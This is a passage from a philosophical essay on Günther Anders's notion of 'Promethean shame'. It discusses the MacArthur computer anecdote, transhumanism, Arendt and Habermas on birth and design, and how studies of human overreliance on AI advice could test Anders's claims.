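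The machines of the time make the story still less likely. *Military Roots*, a chapter on the origins of the computer, reports that the American armed services largely financed the computer's development after the war. According to the Computer History Museum's *Military/Aerospace*, the ENIAC, completed in 1946, produced ballistics tables and refined designs for the hydrogen bomb. IBM built its model 701, the "Defense Calculator", mainly in response to the Korean War, but according to History of Computer Communications it did not come off the production line until December 1952, twenty months after the dismissal. By 1951 the Census Bureau had a UNIVAC computer, which could classify citizens by sex, income, education and so on. People had already reduced all these jobs to arithmetic, and somebody would have had to do the same for a world war before a machine could evaluate one.

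Anyone brought up on the newspaper reports of the time might well accept that an electronic brain had overruled a general. Barton (1950), in *New Robot Brain Unveiled at UCLA*, told readers of the *Los Angeles Times* that a "robot genius" promised to be as valuable as any secret weapon. The machine could solve 150 simultaneous equations in four hours. Ghosts of DC's *Washington's First AI Panic Happened in 1950* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* on the Census Bureau's UNIVAC, "an eight-foot-tall mathematical genius".

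People later told a similar story about the Vietnam War. In the version in Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* (2017), officials in 1967 fed a Pentagon computer the numbers of ships, tanks, helicopters and everything else they could count, and asked when they would win. James Willbanks, the military historian who tells the story, calls it apocryphal. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* repeats the MacArthur story on Anders's authority, without calling it apocryphal, as the moment when the outsourcing of decisions about war began.

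Anders was nearly right about MacArthur's new job, and the actual job would have suited his argument even better. In 1952 the general became chairman of Remington Rand, which made typewriters and also the UNIVAC computer. That November CBS used a UNIVAC to predict the result of the presidential election, and according to History of Computer Communications, the public came to treat the name as another word for computer. Early in the evening the machine forecast a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower. In this actual disagreement between a computer and human experts, during a national broadcast, the experts trusted their own judgment and held the forecast back. The votes then proved the forecast right.

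Without the electric brain, the MacArthur case is no evidence that anyone obeyed a machine in 1951, but it can still serve as quite a good thought experiment. Anders sees that a method which accepts only numbers will exclude the question of justice without anyone deciding to exclude it. The machine isn't essential, since a committee of accountants filling in the same forms would exclude it too. The actual dispute over Korea, which arithmetic alone cannot settle, shows how much such a method would leave out. Forces News describes a historical consensus that Truman was right to fight a limited war, which saved South Korea without a larger conflict with Russia or China. The historian Niall Ferguson objects that this restraint gave the enemy little reason to agree to terms, so the talks dragged on for two years.

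Anders is less persuasive when he says that just asking the machine was the defeat. A president who asks a computer for an estimate and remains free to ignore it has given up no more than one who asks an economist. He gives up more only when nobody may overrule the answer. Anders builds that condition into his story, but the real Truman never accepted anything like it.

### Obedience without shame

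Even if the story were entirely true, it would not show that shame leads to obedience. MacArthur is the one who suffers, but he did not choose to consult the machine, and he responds to his humiliation by planning revenge. The officials who did choose to consult it show no sign of suffering. Anders himself writes that this was the first time humanity felt no shame at shaming itself in public. The order of events also does not fit his theory. MacArthur's humiliation begins when the others hand the decision to the machine, so in this case deference produces the shame.

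Anders could answer that the officials had deserted so completely that they no longer noticed their shame. He does mention their shame once, when he says they would have been ashamed to put a moral question to so objective a machine. This is psychologically believable, since many people have kept quiet in a meeting about an objection they couldn't put into figures. But they were probably worried about looking soft in front of their colleagues, which is shame before people rather than before a machine.

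In his essay on the atomic bomb, Anders gives a different reason for handing decisions to machines. People build "oracle machines", he writes, to remove the last danger that their conscience might speak up. In the English version in Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism*, the machines take over the responsibility, and people feel "as much gratitude as triumph". They declare themselves blameless, as Pontius Pilate did before sending Jesus to his death. Someone who feels grateful and triumphant at being rid of a burden is hardly ashamed. He doesn't even have to think the machine superior, as long as other people accept its answer as an excuse.

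Anders says that a complicated organisation would have much the same effect even if there were no robots. Each specialist conscientiously performs his own step without seeing the whole. Anders sums this up in one of his invented Molussian proverbs, that dirt divided by a thousand is clean. So by his own account, people can lose their sense of responsibility even when neither shame nor a machine is involved.

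A government minister who can fund flood barriers for only ten of the forty towns that want them might let a program choose. She may do so because its past forecasts were better than her officials', or because the thirty disappointed towns will then find it harder to accuse her of favouring her friends. How good these reasons are doesn't depend on whether she has ever felt ashamed before a machine, and she may even be proud of the program. Institutions that defer to software today can have the same reasons.

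Shame would explain obedience only if these reasons were missing. Suppose the minister knows the program is out of date, her officials have better evidence, and nobody would blame her for changing the list. If she still follows the list because she feels that someone who was merely born has no business contradicting something calculated, she is obeying out of Promethean shame. Anders describes nobody like her. He does mention a shame that would work against obedience. He writes that anyone who realised that thousands of people owed their lives to a machine's "no" might want to sink into the ground. An endnote explains that this would be shame at the existence of Promethean shame, and perhaps the first corrective to it.

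The remedy depends on why people defer. Political Theology Network points out that Anders criticised people for complying as much as he criticised technology, so he must have thought that they could stop. If the minister is looking for an excuse, parliament can require her to sign the decision in her own name and defend it. That rule won't give her the confidence to disagree with the program if she defers because she is ashamed of having been born, though it will still make her sign.

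## Whether being born is a defect

Someone can be ashamed of having been born rather than made only if he already thinks that manufactured things are superior to people. Whether anyone feels this shame is a question for psychologists, but the ranking is a value judgment that could be right even if nobody felt ashamed.

Anders never sets it out as an argument, but the air force instructor who called the human being a "faulty construction" would need something like this:

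1. People can correct and improve whatever they have designed.
2. A thing that people can improve is better than a thing that they cannot.
3. Nobody designed human beings.
4. So human beings are worse than designed things.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Growers have been improving apples for thousands of years, although nobody designed the first apple tree. To reach his conclusion, the instructor would have to claim that people can improve only what they have designed. That claim is false, because opticians improve people's eyesight without having designed their eyes. The instructor's own work also counts against it, since he improves pilots' skills by training them and nobody designed the pilots.

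It is also odd to admire a thing just because people can improve it. Needing an update every month doesn't make a phone better than a hammer that has never needed one. We care about correcting things when they have faults, and a fault usually presupposes a purpose. A blunt knife is defective because knives are for cutting. Anders had long denied that human beings have a purpose of this kind. Political Theology Network describes a myth he wrote for early drafts of his novel *The Molussian Catacomb*, in which the gods finish the world and grow bored because every creature in it follows its purpose. So they add one more creature, kneaded but not baked, which has no purpose and therefore can't fall short of one.

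But "defect" can also mean something that is bad for the person who has it. A baby with a hole in its heart has a defect in this sense, whether or not anybody designed hearts. People who want to redesign the body need only this meaning, so they can drop the comparison with designed things.

### The case for redesign

Transhumanists want to use technology to change the human body and mind far beyond what medicine now attempts. The philosopher Max More, a leading advocate of the movement, defines transhumanism partly as the study of technologies that will let people "overcome fundamental human limitations". *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* quotes this definition and comments that More plays down transhumanists' faith that the benefits will outweigh the harms.

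More makes the case in "A Letter to Mother Nature" (1999). He thanks nature for her work so far, then complains that she did much of it badly. People fall ill, and they age and die just as they are becoming wise. They have poor memories and little control over their impulses, and other animals have sharper senses. He adds that she forgot to supply an operating manual. More therefore announces a series of amendments to the "human constitution", starting with one to abolish ageing and death, and promises to make her proud.

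The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar case in a fable about a dragon that eats thousands of people every day. The kingdom's wise men have found many reasons to accept this, but then a small boy says he wants his grandmother back. The dragon stands for ageing, which Bostrom argues people should fight.

The roboticist Hans Moravec went further in *Mind Children* (1988) and described how a robot surgeon might move a mind into a computer. The surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. Once he can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes that layer and starts on the next. At the end the skull is empty and the patient's thoughts continue in the program. Moravec believes the patient has survived, because he takes a person to be a pattern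 rather than the material that carries it. A computer could also store a copy of the mind in case of accidents.

The dying man in California who complained that there were no spare men would have welcomed Moravec's copies, but Anders's point that a replacement is somebody else applies to them too. If the surgeon copies the brain and leaves the original in place, the patient is still going to die, and it may not comfort him much that somebody else has his memories. Moravec could reply that people would get used to thinking of a copy as themselves, and they might, but that wouldn't make the belief true.

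### Shame or ambition

Some of Anders's readers see shame in all this. A writer for the Hannah Arendt Center connects it with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hopes that people will merge with their computers. On this reading, Kurzweil wants to be a product with interchangeable parts, as Anders said ashamed people do. Kurzweil does resemble them. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calls the present human body "version 1.0" and complains that it fails easily and needs a lot of upkeep, much as Anders's instructor might have.

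The same writer points out that René Descartes had already reasoned that if he had made himself, he would have done it better. Descartes published that thought in 1641 as part of a proof that God exists, so he evidently found fault with himself without comparing himself to a computer.

By Anders's distinction between pride and shame, More sounds like the proud self-made man rather than T., the ashamed visitor to the technical exhibition. He writes to nature as a grown-up son who is grateful to his mother but no longer obeys her, and he talks of amending a constitution. Anders thought this type was dying out, but it seems to have survived in California.

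One test is whether the wish would survive if all the machines disappeared. Bostrom's boy would still want his grandmother. Moravec is a more awkward case. He writes that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", since its makers would still have to build it out of proteins, and that a long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it gaping at brilliant machines that explained their discoveries in baby talk. Both thoughts depend on the machines, and he ranks the made above the born as bluntly as anyone Anders quotes.

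Yet Moravec calls that prospect disappointing and wants to join in. He also calls the machines our children, as a proud parent would. Anders could answer that these authors' confidence hides shame, but he could say that of anyone's confidence. Their writing is better evidence of ambition than of shame, though in Moravec's case the ambition is mixed with envy.

### Arendt on beginning something new

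The political theorist Hannah Arendt, Anders's first wife, found the same wish to be self-made in *The Human Condition* (1958), but she judged birth very differently. Her book opens with the satellite that went into orbit in 1957. She noticed that people's first reaction was relief, rather than pride or awe, at a step towards escaping their "imprisonment to the earth". She saw the same wish to escape in attempts to create life in a test tube and in hopes of living far beyond a hundred. The future man whom scientists promised seemed to her to be rebelling against human existence as "a free gift from nowhere" and wanting to exchange it for something he had made himself. Such rebellion is closer to Anders's Promethean pride than to his Promethean shame.

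Arendt's defence of birth depends on her account of action. She distinguishes action from labour, which keeps the body alive, and from work, which produces lasting things such as tables and houses. People act when they start something among other people, as the founders of a republic do. Arendt argues that they can do so because each of them was once a newcomer, a condition she calls "natality". She compares speaking and acting to a second birth, in which people take up the beginning that came into the world with them. She adds that action would be an unnecessary luxury if human beings were endless copies of one model, as predictable as any other thing.

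T. is ashamed of being born because nobody calculated his birth, while Arendt values birth because nobody can calculate what will come of it. Each attitude suits some occasions. An officer who needs a pilot to pull a lever at the right second has reason to wish people were more like machines, but anyone waiting for two families to end a feud should be glad that people are less predictable than machines. Arendt knew that people also begin terrible things, and she thought they could live with the consequences only because they can forgive one another and keep promises.

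Arendt also had a reply for people who felt humbled by the first computers. If human beings were simply animals with superior brain power, she wrote, the new machines would be homunculi, or little artificial humans. She thought the machines proved only that reckoning had never been the highest human capacity. Her reply depends on her claim that beginning something is different in kind from reckoning, so it won't comfort someone who doubts that claim.

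Arendt gives a good reason to be glad of newcomers, and it holds even if someone designed them. A baby that a laboratory assembled gene by gene would still arrive as a stranger and might still astonish its makers. In Arendt's terms, they would deprive it of something only if they managed to make it predictable.

### Habermas on having no designer

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to show that a designer would do harm even if the design were good. He was thinking of parents who might one day choose their children's genes. His opponents were "liberal eugenicists", who want the state to stay neutral and leave such choices to parents.

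*The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, the main essay in Habermas's book, starts from the everyday distinction between what has grown and what somebody has made. A farmer or a doctor has to respect the way a living thing works by itself, while a carpenter can cut wood as he likes. A girl who learns that her parents programmed her genes finds that they treated her body as material. Habermas suspects that this could damage her sense of being the author of her life, because another person's intentions are built into her, and her sense of being her parents' equal, because they designed her and she can never design them. He quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who feared that the power to design people would end in "the future bondage of the living to the dead".

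This argument doesn't imply that bodies turn out better when nobody designs them. Left to chance, the girl may have a weak heart and no ear for music. Her only advantage is that nobody else decided what she should be. T. was troubled that nobody had made him, but for Habermas, not having been made is part of what allows T. to be anybody's equal.

Habermas makes an exception for therapy. If an illness is so terrible that everyone can be expected to want to avoid it, a doctor may treat the embryo as the person it will become and presume that person's consent, but nobody can presume a child's consent to being made tall.

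Habermas also draws on natality, and Bennett (2021) argues that his liberal critics have missed how far he departs from Arendt. Habermas reads her as reasoning directly from the biological fact of birth. He is more concerned with how people would understand themselves if they knew someone had interfered with their genes.

Liberal eugenicists reply that parents already shape their children with tutors, training camps and even growth hormone. Habermas answers that a teenager can argue with her upbringing but not with her genes. His answer makes genes sound more like instructions than they are. Metapsychology's reviewer of *The Future of Human Nature* suggests that he misunderstands how the genome shapes an organism, and Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* adds that many biologists would not distinguish so sharply between what is grown and what is made. A girl whose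 parents chose genes linked to musical talent can still refuse to practise, and she may find it easier to ignore those genes than to forget a mother who sat her at a piano every day from the age of three.

The danger Habermas describes therefore depends largely on what the family believes. Parents who pay for musical genes probably expect a musician, and a daughter who thinks her genes determine her future may feel that she is living out someone else's plan. That harm would be real, but her parents' expectations would cause most of it.

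### What Anders objected to

Anders did not believe in the authority of natural limits, although he is easy to mistake for a third defender of the natural human being. Public Discourse, for example, discusses him alongside a complaint that technology frees people from "any sense of the authority of natural limits". But in the seventh section of his essay, Anders insists that he is no "metaphysical conservative", by which he means someone who thinks the world has a proper order that people must preserve.

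Even if every species had stayed the same since the beginning, he argues, this would prove nothing about what ought to be. He thinks science has left us a world indifferent to good and evil, where moral questions are like "cut flowers", without roots, and concern only human beings.

Anders therefore objects to human engineering only because people who alter themselves for their devices stop being their own measure. He adds that they also lose some or all of their freedom. Compared with them, he finds the builders of the Tower of Babel almost innocent, because they went too far only in the size of what they built and nobody had told them how high a tower was allowed to be. The only limit he can find for human products is human beings themselves: people have gone too far when they can no longer keep up with what they have made, and he thinks they have reached that point.

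Anders calls this attitude "hybrid humility", which is a pun. In German, *hybrid* can mean either presumptuous, from the Greek *hubris*, or crossbred. The human engineer is presumptuous, and what he produces is a cross between a maker and a product. He is also humble, because he alters himself to suit the machines.

Anders uses the religious ban on suicide to show that presumption and humility can go together. Religions accuse a person who kills himself of destroying what only a higher power may destroy, not of trying to become a god. He is presumptuous even as he makes himself nothing. Anders thinks human engineering is worse in one respect, because death would have come anyway, whereas the human engineer invents an injury to himself that no god would have inflicted. Anders imagines a theologian in the year 2000 writing that man had made himself a master only so that he could become a servant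 in a new way.

According to Against the Current (2026), Anders presented his book as a defence of human dignity. For him, dignity can't rest on a sacred human nature, so it has to rest on people setting their own standards. This makes his position more consistent than it first appears, but it also leaves him with less to object to. A woman who wants to live for three hundred years because she enjoys her life is setting her own standard, so Anders has no reason to object to her, or to Bostrom's boy, though he does have reason to object to Moravec.

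Anders also weakens his case by dismissing people's motives. He grants that human engineers may hope to relieve other miseries, then says that only the fact counts, not their argument. But he complains that they work for the sake of the devices, and nobody can know their purpose without listening to their reasons.

Anders himself wanted people to change. Political Theology Network reports that he called for new spiritual exercises to train the soul to grasp what people can now do. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have since proposed looking for drugs or genetic changes that would make people morally better, because human moral feelings developed in small groups and cope badly with modern weapons. This mismatch closely resembles Anders's Promethean gap. If such a drug led people to get rid of the hydrogen bomb, humans would still be the standard for judging the device,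 but governments that handed it out so that they could safely keep the bomb would again be changing people to suit the device.

### A pacemaker, a pill and an embryo

A pacemaker sends an electrical pulse to the heart when its rhythm is too slow. Arne Larsson, the Swedish engineer who received the first implanted one in 1958, went through more than twenty and lived to eighty-six. He had the replaceable parts that Anders thought people envied, and he used them to go on living as the same person, who could not himself be replaced.

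Anders has no reason to object to a pacemaker. He expressly distinguishes medicine from human engineering, and here the engineers fit the device to the patient. He had also seen people who lacked such help. At fifteen, according to the writer for the Hannah Arendt Center, he passed a row of soldiers at a railway station who had lost their legs and were leaning against a wall on their stumps. Nobody would say that a man in that row who asked for artificial legs had deserted to the machines. Habermas can approve of a pacemaker too, since an adult patient consents to it. A transhumanist will ask why doctors who could build a heart that lasted two hundred years should stop at a normal heartbeat. Anders's principle gives them no reason to stop there, although Arendt would suspect the patient of trying to escape the human condition.

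A packer on a night shift who takes amphetamines to keep up with a sorting machine is much closer to what Anders feared. The machine could run more slowly, but the packer changes his body instead. Habermas's argument about genes doesn't apply to him, because he is an adult and took the pills himself. But a transhumanist who believes in a right to alter one's own body must also believe in a right to leave it alone, and the packer hardly has that right if he will lose his job without the pills.

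However, somebody chose the machine's speed, and the reason matters. If the manager says that it would be a shame to waste such a capable machine, he is treating its capacity as a duty, as Anders describes. If he says that a slower line would lose the contract, the packer is serving a customer and an employer, and a union could help him more than a philosopher of technology could. A surgeon might take the same drug to stay awake through a long emergency operation, but she would be judging herself by what the patient needs.

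Choosing an embryo is harder to judge. In a fertility clinic, an embryologist can test a few cells from each of several embryos and transfer one embryo to the womb. Chance combined the genes in every embryo, so the parents selected their child without designing her, and she was still born rather than made.

Suppose the parents want to avoid Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills children before they are five. Habermas presumes that a person would consent to being spared an evil this extreme. But the parents reject the affected embryo rather than cure it, so there will never be a person who can confirm that consent. Habermas admits that it is unclear what presumed consent could mean in such a case. Anders's objection doesn't apply, because the parents are thinking of a child's suffering, not of a machine.

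Parents whose embryos are all healthy might choose the one with the best predicted mathematical ability because they want a child who can keep up with computers. Anders would recognise the instructor's way of thinking here, since the parents have let machines set the standard for a person who doesn't exist yet. The daughter can't complain that the choice harmed her, because otherwise she would never have lived, but she can complain if her parents spend eighteen years reminding her what they chose her for. She may also give up mathematics at fifteen and take up the trombone, which is the kind of unpredictability Arendt associated with birth.

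## What evidence would support the idea

Anyone who wants to test Anders's idea has to divide it into five claims, because they need different evidence:

1. *The inferiority claim.* People rank themselves below machines.
2. *The shame claim.* They are ashamed of this.
3. *The birth claim.* Their shame concerns having been born rather than made.
4. *The deference claim.* They give way to machines more than the machines' accuracy warrants.
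5. *The causal claim.* The low ranking and the shame about birth bring about the deference.

Shame and excessive deference to machines could each occur without the other.

### What would count for and against each claim

A junior doctor in an emergency department checks wrist X-rays for broken bones. A program does the same job and makes fewer mistakes.

If a doctor says that a program is better than she is at finding fractures, she is right, but this doesn't support Anders's claim that people rank themselves lower as a kind of being. His claim would gain support if, after a year of working with the program, she thought less of her judgment in matters where the program plays no part, such as how to give a patient bad news. Evidence against it would be doctors readily admitting that the program finds more fractures but thinking as well of themselves as before. Asking doctors only "Is the program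 better than you?" can't distinguish between recognizing the program's greater skill and feeling inferior as a being.

It would support the shame claim if a radiologist covered up her own reading of an X-ray whenever the program's reading was beside it, even though no colleague would ever see either. It would also support the claim if she called herself ashamed before an interviewer had used the word. It would count against the claim if doctors in her position were only annoyed, amused or worried about their jobs, and had no wish to hide. A loss of confidence would be weak evidence either way, because she could doubt how well she reads X-rays without being ashamed.

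The birth claim is the hardest to test because people dislike being outperformed by anyone or anything. Comparing a machine with an animal would help. A customs officer may work with both a scanner and a dog that find drugs he would miss. The dog, like him, was born. If he feels equally inferior to both, his feeling has nothing to do with birth. If he feels inferior only to the scanner, the birth claim gains some support, although officers also tend to be fond of their dogs, which could explain the difference.

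Researchers could also vary what people know about the machine. Anders thought machines made people ashamed because engineers had calculated every part of the machines. But engineers train many of today's AI programs on examples and cannot fully explain how the finished programs work. If Anders was right about the cause, people who learn this should feel less shame.

Researchers would support the deference claim by showing that people follow machines more than the machines' accuracy justifies. Evidence that people follow them about as much as they should, or less, would count against it. To test whether shame causes the deference, researchers would need an experiment that changes how ashamed people are without changing their opinion of the machine's accuracy, then measures whether they follow it more or less. A correlation would not be enough, because people may become ashamed only after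 they defer.

### What reliance experiments can test

In a typical reliance experiment, people solve a problem, receive advice from an AI program and give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies. Many also included questionnaires, most often about confidence, trust, mental effort, or how useful and understandable the advice was. Shame isn't among the common topics, so these experiments bear directly only on the claim about deference.

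Deference to a machine does not show that a person feels inferior to it, even if shame always causes deference. Suppose 100 doctors at a hospital use a program, and the 10 who are ashamed of being inferior to it all defer to it. Another 40 also defer because they are tired, busy or impressed by the program's record. A researcher who concludes that all 50 are ashamed will be wrong about 40 of them. If shame does not always cause deference, ashamed doctors might defer no more often than anyone else, and their deference would then be no evidence of shame.

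Deference to machines can plausibly have causes other than shame. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that overreliance may come from too much trust, plain error or a wish to avoid responsibility. An adviser's good reputation can also be enough to make people defer without feeling ashamed. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets and found that people moved their judgements further towards the advice when researchers had described the adviser as good.

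Even trust, which researchers have studied for decades, is hard to infer from behaviour. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, cite experiments in which the trust people reported in a machine did not match how much they used it. Researchers studying shame will therefore have to measure it separately from behaviour.

### Overreliance and under-reliance

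Researchers usually ask for each decision twice, before and after the advice. They need the earlier answer because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI already agree. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore counts only cases of initial disagreement:

Overreliance rate = cases where the person switches to wrong advice ÷ all cases where she first disagreed with wrong advice

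Under-reliance rate = cases where the person refuses right advice ÷ all cases where she first disagreed with right advice

Other researchers count successes instead of failures. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, out of those where she starts out wrong and the advice is right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she keeps her answer, out of those where she starts out right and the advice is wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, relative AI reliance is 1 minus the under-reliance rate, and relative self-reliance is 1 minus the overreliance rate.

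Researchers need both measures to find out whether people can tell good advice from bad. A doctor who accepts all of a program's advice has a perfect relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0. If she tosses a coin whenever she disagrees with the program, she will score about 0.5 on each. In yes-or-no decisions, the two scores add up to 1 for anyone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, so only a sum above 1 suggests that someone can tell them apart.

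### A hundred X-rays

Suppose the doctor reads 100 X-rays alone and is right on 70 of them. The program is right on 85, and she would have been right on 9 of its 15 errors. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 61 | 9 | 70 |
| Doctor wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

She and the program disagree on 33 X-rays. If she always follows the program, she accepts all its errors, so her overreliance rate is 100 per cent, but she gets 85 right instead of the 70 she would get alone. If she could tell perfectly when to follow it, she would accept its answer on 24 of the disagreements, keep her own on the other 9 and get 94 right. She can't do better by choosing between the two answers, because both are wrong on the remaining 6 X-rays.

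If she followed the program in 24 of the 33 disagreements, chosen at random, she would get about 81 right on average. She would accept fewer of the program's errors than someone who always follows it, but score worse. So it matters a great deal which advice people follow, as well as how much. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case. With an AI that is right two thirds of the time, a person who follows two thirds of its recommendations could score anything from 33 to 100 per cent.

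Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two kinds of mistake. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her own first answer)

They compare this with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. A person over-relies if her level is higher than the ideal and under-relies if it is lower. She can also lose points by following the AI on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. The doctor who picks 24 disagreements at random has the same reliance level as a perfect judge, so all 13 points she loses are discrimination loss.

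How often a doctor should follow the program depends on what the X-rays show. If careful study would reveal every error the program makes, an ideal doctor follows it in 24 of 33 disagreements, or 73 per cent, and a doctor who always follows it relies on it too much. But if nothing in the X-rays distinguishes its errors from its successes, the ideal doctor always follows it, because it is right in most of the disagreements. Its accuracy then justifies total deference, even though a doctor who always follows it accepts the same 15 errors in both cases.

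*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a similar point with two identical loan applications. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays the loan and the other defaults. If researchers judge reliance by the outcome, the bank was right to follow the advice once and wrong to follow it the other time, though nobody could have told the applications apart. The paper instead calls reliance appropriate when a person follows an AI that she can expect to do better than she would. The deference claim needs this standard because otherwise anyone who follows an excellent but imperfect machine will eventually count as deferring too much.

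People can follow much of an AI's wrong advice, and so have a high overreliance rate, while still deferring to it too little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants who saw only its overall verdict followed 56 per cent of its wrong advice, but they also rejected about a third of its right advice. They scored 62 per cent, whereas always following the AI would have scored 75 per cent.

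### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a photograph shows 200 people. A program estimates 300, and he changes his answer to 260. He has moved 60 per cent of the way toward the program's estimate, so the weight he gave its advice is (260 − 200) ÷ (300 − 200) = 0.6. The weight would be 0 if he had ignored the advice and 1 if he had adopted it completely.

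*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the weight can be negative when people move away from the advice, or greater than 1 when they overshoot it. It can also be unstable when the advice is close to the original guess. If the program had said 202 and he had moved from 200 to 210, the weight would be 5, but that would not mean he deferred five times as much as someone who moved to exactly 202.

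Averages can also mislead. As Love and colleagues explain, someone who ignores the advice 70 per cent of the time and adopts it the other 30 gives it an average weight of 0.3, although he never compromised between the advice and his own judgment. The average also depends on which participants researchers include. In the pension experiment reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), the average weight was 0.51 among people who revised their choices, but 0.41 when it included the 77 who changed nothing.

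How much weight is too much depends on how good the adviser is. If a person's estimate and the adviser's are independent and equally good, it makes sense for him to move halfway toward the adviser's, because averaging cancels out some of the errors. It makes sense to move further if the adviser is better. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* converts the weight he gives the advice, *w*, into a ratio, *w* ÷ (1 − *w*), which is how precise he takes the adviser to be compared with himself. A weight of 0.8 means he treats the program as four times as precise. That is about right if it really is four times as precise, and far too much if it is no better than he is. The conversion assumes that he weighs the two estimates sensibly, so it can't show whether a high weight comes from a mistaken belief or from a feeling.

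A high weight would also not show that he deferred because the adviser was a machine. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* describes an experiment that addresses this problem. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, then saw advice labeled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. Only the label differed, so if people give the algorithm more weight, they must be responding to what they think of algorithms.

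### Can anything count against Anders?

Anders held that ashamed people may hide their shame, so it is hard to see what T. could have done at the exhibition to prove him wrong. But this flexibility can also undermine his evidence. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. If ashamed visitors are just as likely as everyone else to walk past the machines with their heads up, they are no more likely to look at the floor, and T.'s lowered eyes don't support Anders. If he treats lowered eyes as evidence for his theory, he has to treat their absence as at least some evidence against it.

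The best reply on his behalf is that people may feel shame but hide it. They can control their faces and what they say about themselves, but probably not everything they do. The shame should still appear in indirect measures, such as how long they are willing to look at their own work beside the machine's, or what they would give up to avoid looking at all.

Researchers can test even the idea that some ashamed people hide while others show off. Among people who have just lost to a machine, more should shrink from the comparison, more should flaunt it, and fewer should behave ordinarily than among people who have just lost to another person. But the test only works if researchers decide beforehand which measures will count, because someone who looks for hidden shame after seeing the results can always find an odd gesture to treat as evidence.

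### A study that could fail

Researchers could start with photographs of crowds for which a skilled person and two programs had made the same estimates. Engineers wrote every rule of one program, while the other learned from examples. Each participant sits alone in a booth, remains anonymous and has a job that doesn't involve counting. She estimates the crowds in twenty photographs and then sees her score beside a better one from the skilled person, the program with written rules or the program that learned, depending on her group.

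The computer then offers to replay her estimates next to the winner's, and she can give up part of her fee to skip the replay. The amount she gives up is the indirect measure of shame, and an anonymous questionnaire follows. Some participants will skip the replay because they are bored, but boredom should be about equally common in every group. A fourth group learns that a class of ten-year-olds did better. Most adults would find that a little shaming, so if this group doesn't pay more than the others to avoid the replay, the measure doesn't work and the researchers should start again.

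If Anders is right, participants will pay more to avoid being compared with a program than with the skilled person, or more of them will go to one extreme or the other. The effect should be greatest for the program whose rules were all written by people. If it is equally large for both programs, people may still be ashamed before machines, but the result would count against the claim that they are ashamed of having been born rather than made.

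To test whether shame causes deference, half of each group would do a short exercise after the replay, such as reading how other people had felt about losing and had got over it. Everyone would then fill in the questionnaire, to check that the exercise had made people less ashamed without changing how accurate they thought the adviser was. They would then estimate the size of twenty more crowds with advice, and the researchers would calculate how much weight each person gave the advice. If Anders is right, the exercise should reduce the weight people give to a program's advice more than the weight they give to the skilled person's.

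The shame claim fails if the measure detects the embarrassment of losing to children but finds no extra shame in the groups that lost to a program. The researchers would have to calculate in advance the smallest effect they could detect. Mishra and colleagues calculated that with 240 participants they could reliably detect a difference of 3.7 percentage points in accuracy, and they did not treat smaller differences as proof of no effect. Likewise, a null result in the crowd study would not rule out very faint shame, but it would probably rule out shame strong enough to make people obey.

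The results might also support only some of the claims. Participants might pay a lot to avoid being compared with a program and feel much less ashamed after the exercise, yet follow the program's advice just as closely as people who skipped the exercise. In that case, Anders would be right that machines make people ashamed but wrong that shame is why people defer to them.

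## How far people follow AI advice

In the 1990s, psychologists began using flight simulators to test whether people follow machines too readily. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulated mission while watching a set of gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers explained that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

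When the aid failed to report something that the gauges showed, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. Psychologists call it an *error of omission* when a person misses a problem because the machine hasn't reported it. When the aid told students to do something that the gauges contradicted, they obeyed about 65 per cent of the time. Following a wrong instruction despite evidence against it is an *error of commission*. Mosier and her colleagues found both errors among airline pilots too. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that experts make the same errors as beginners and that practice alone doesn't prevent them.

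The students knew the gauges were never wrong, so anyone who followed the aid against the gauges deferred to it more than its accuracy warranted. That supports the deference claim, at least for busy people with several things to watch. But no student received the same bad instruction from a human co-pilot, so the experiment can't show that they would have trusted a person less.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

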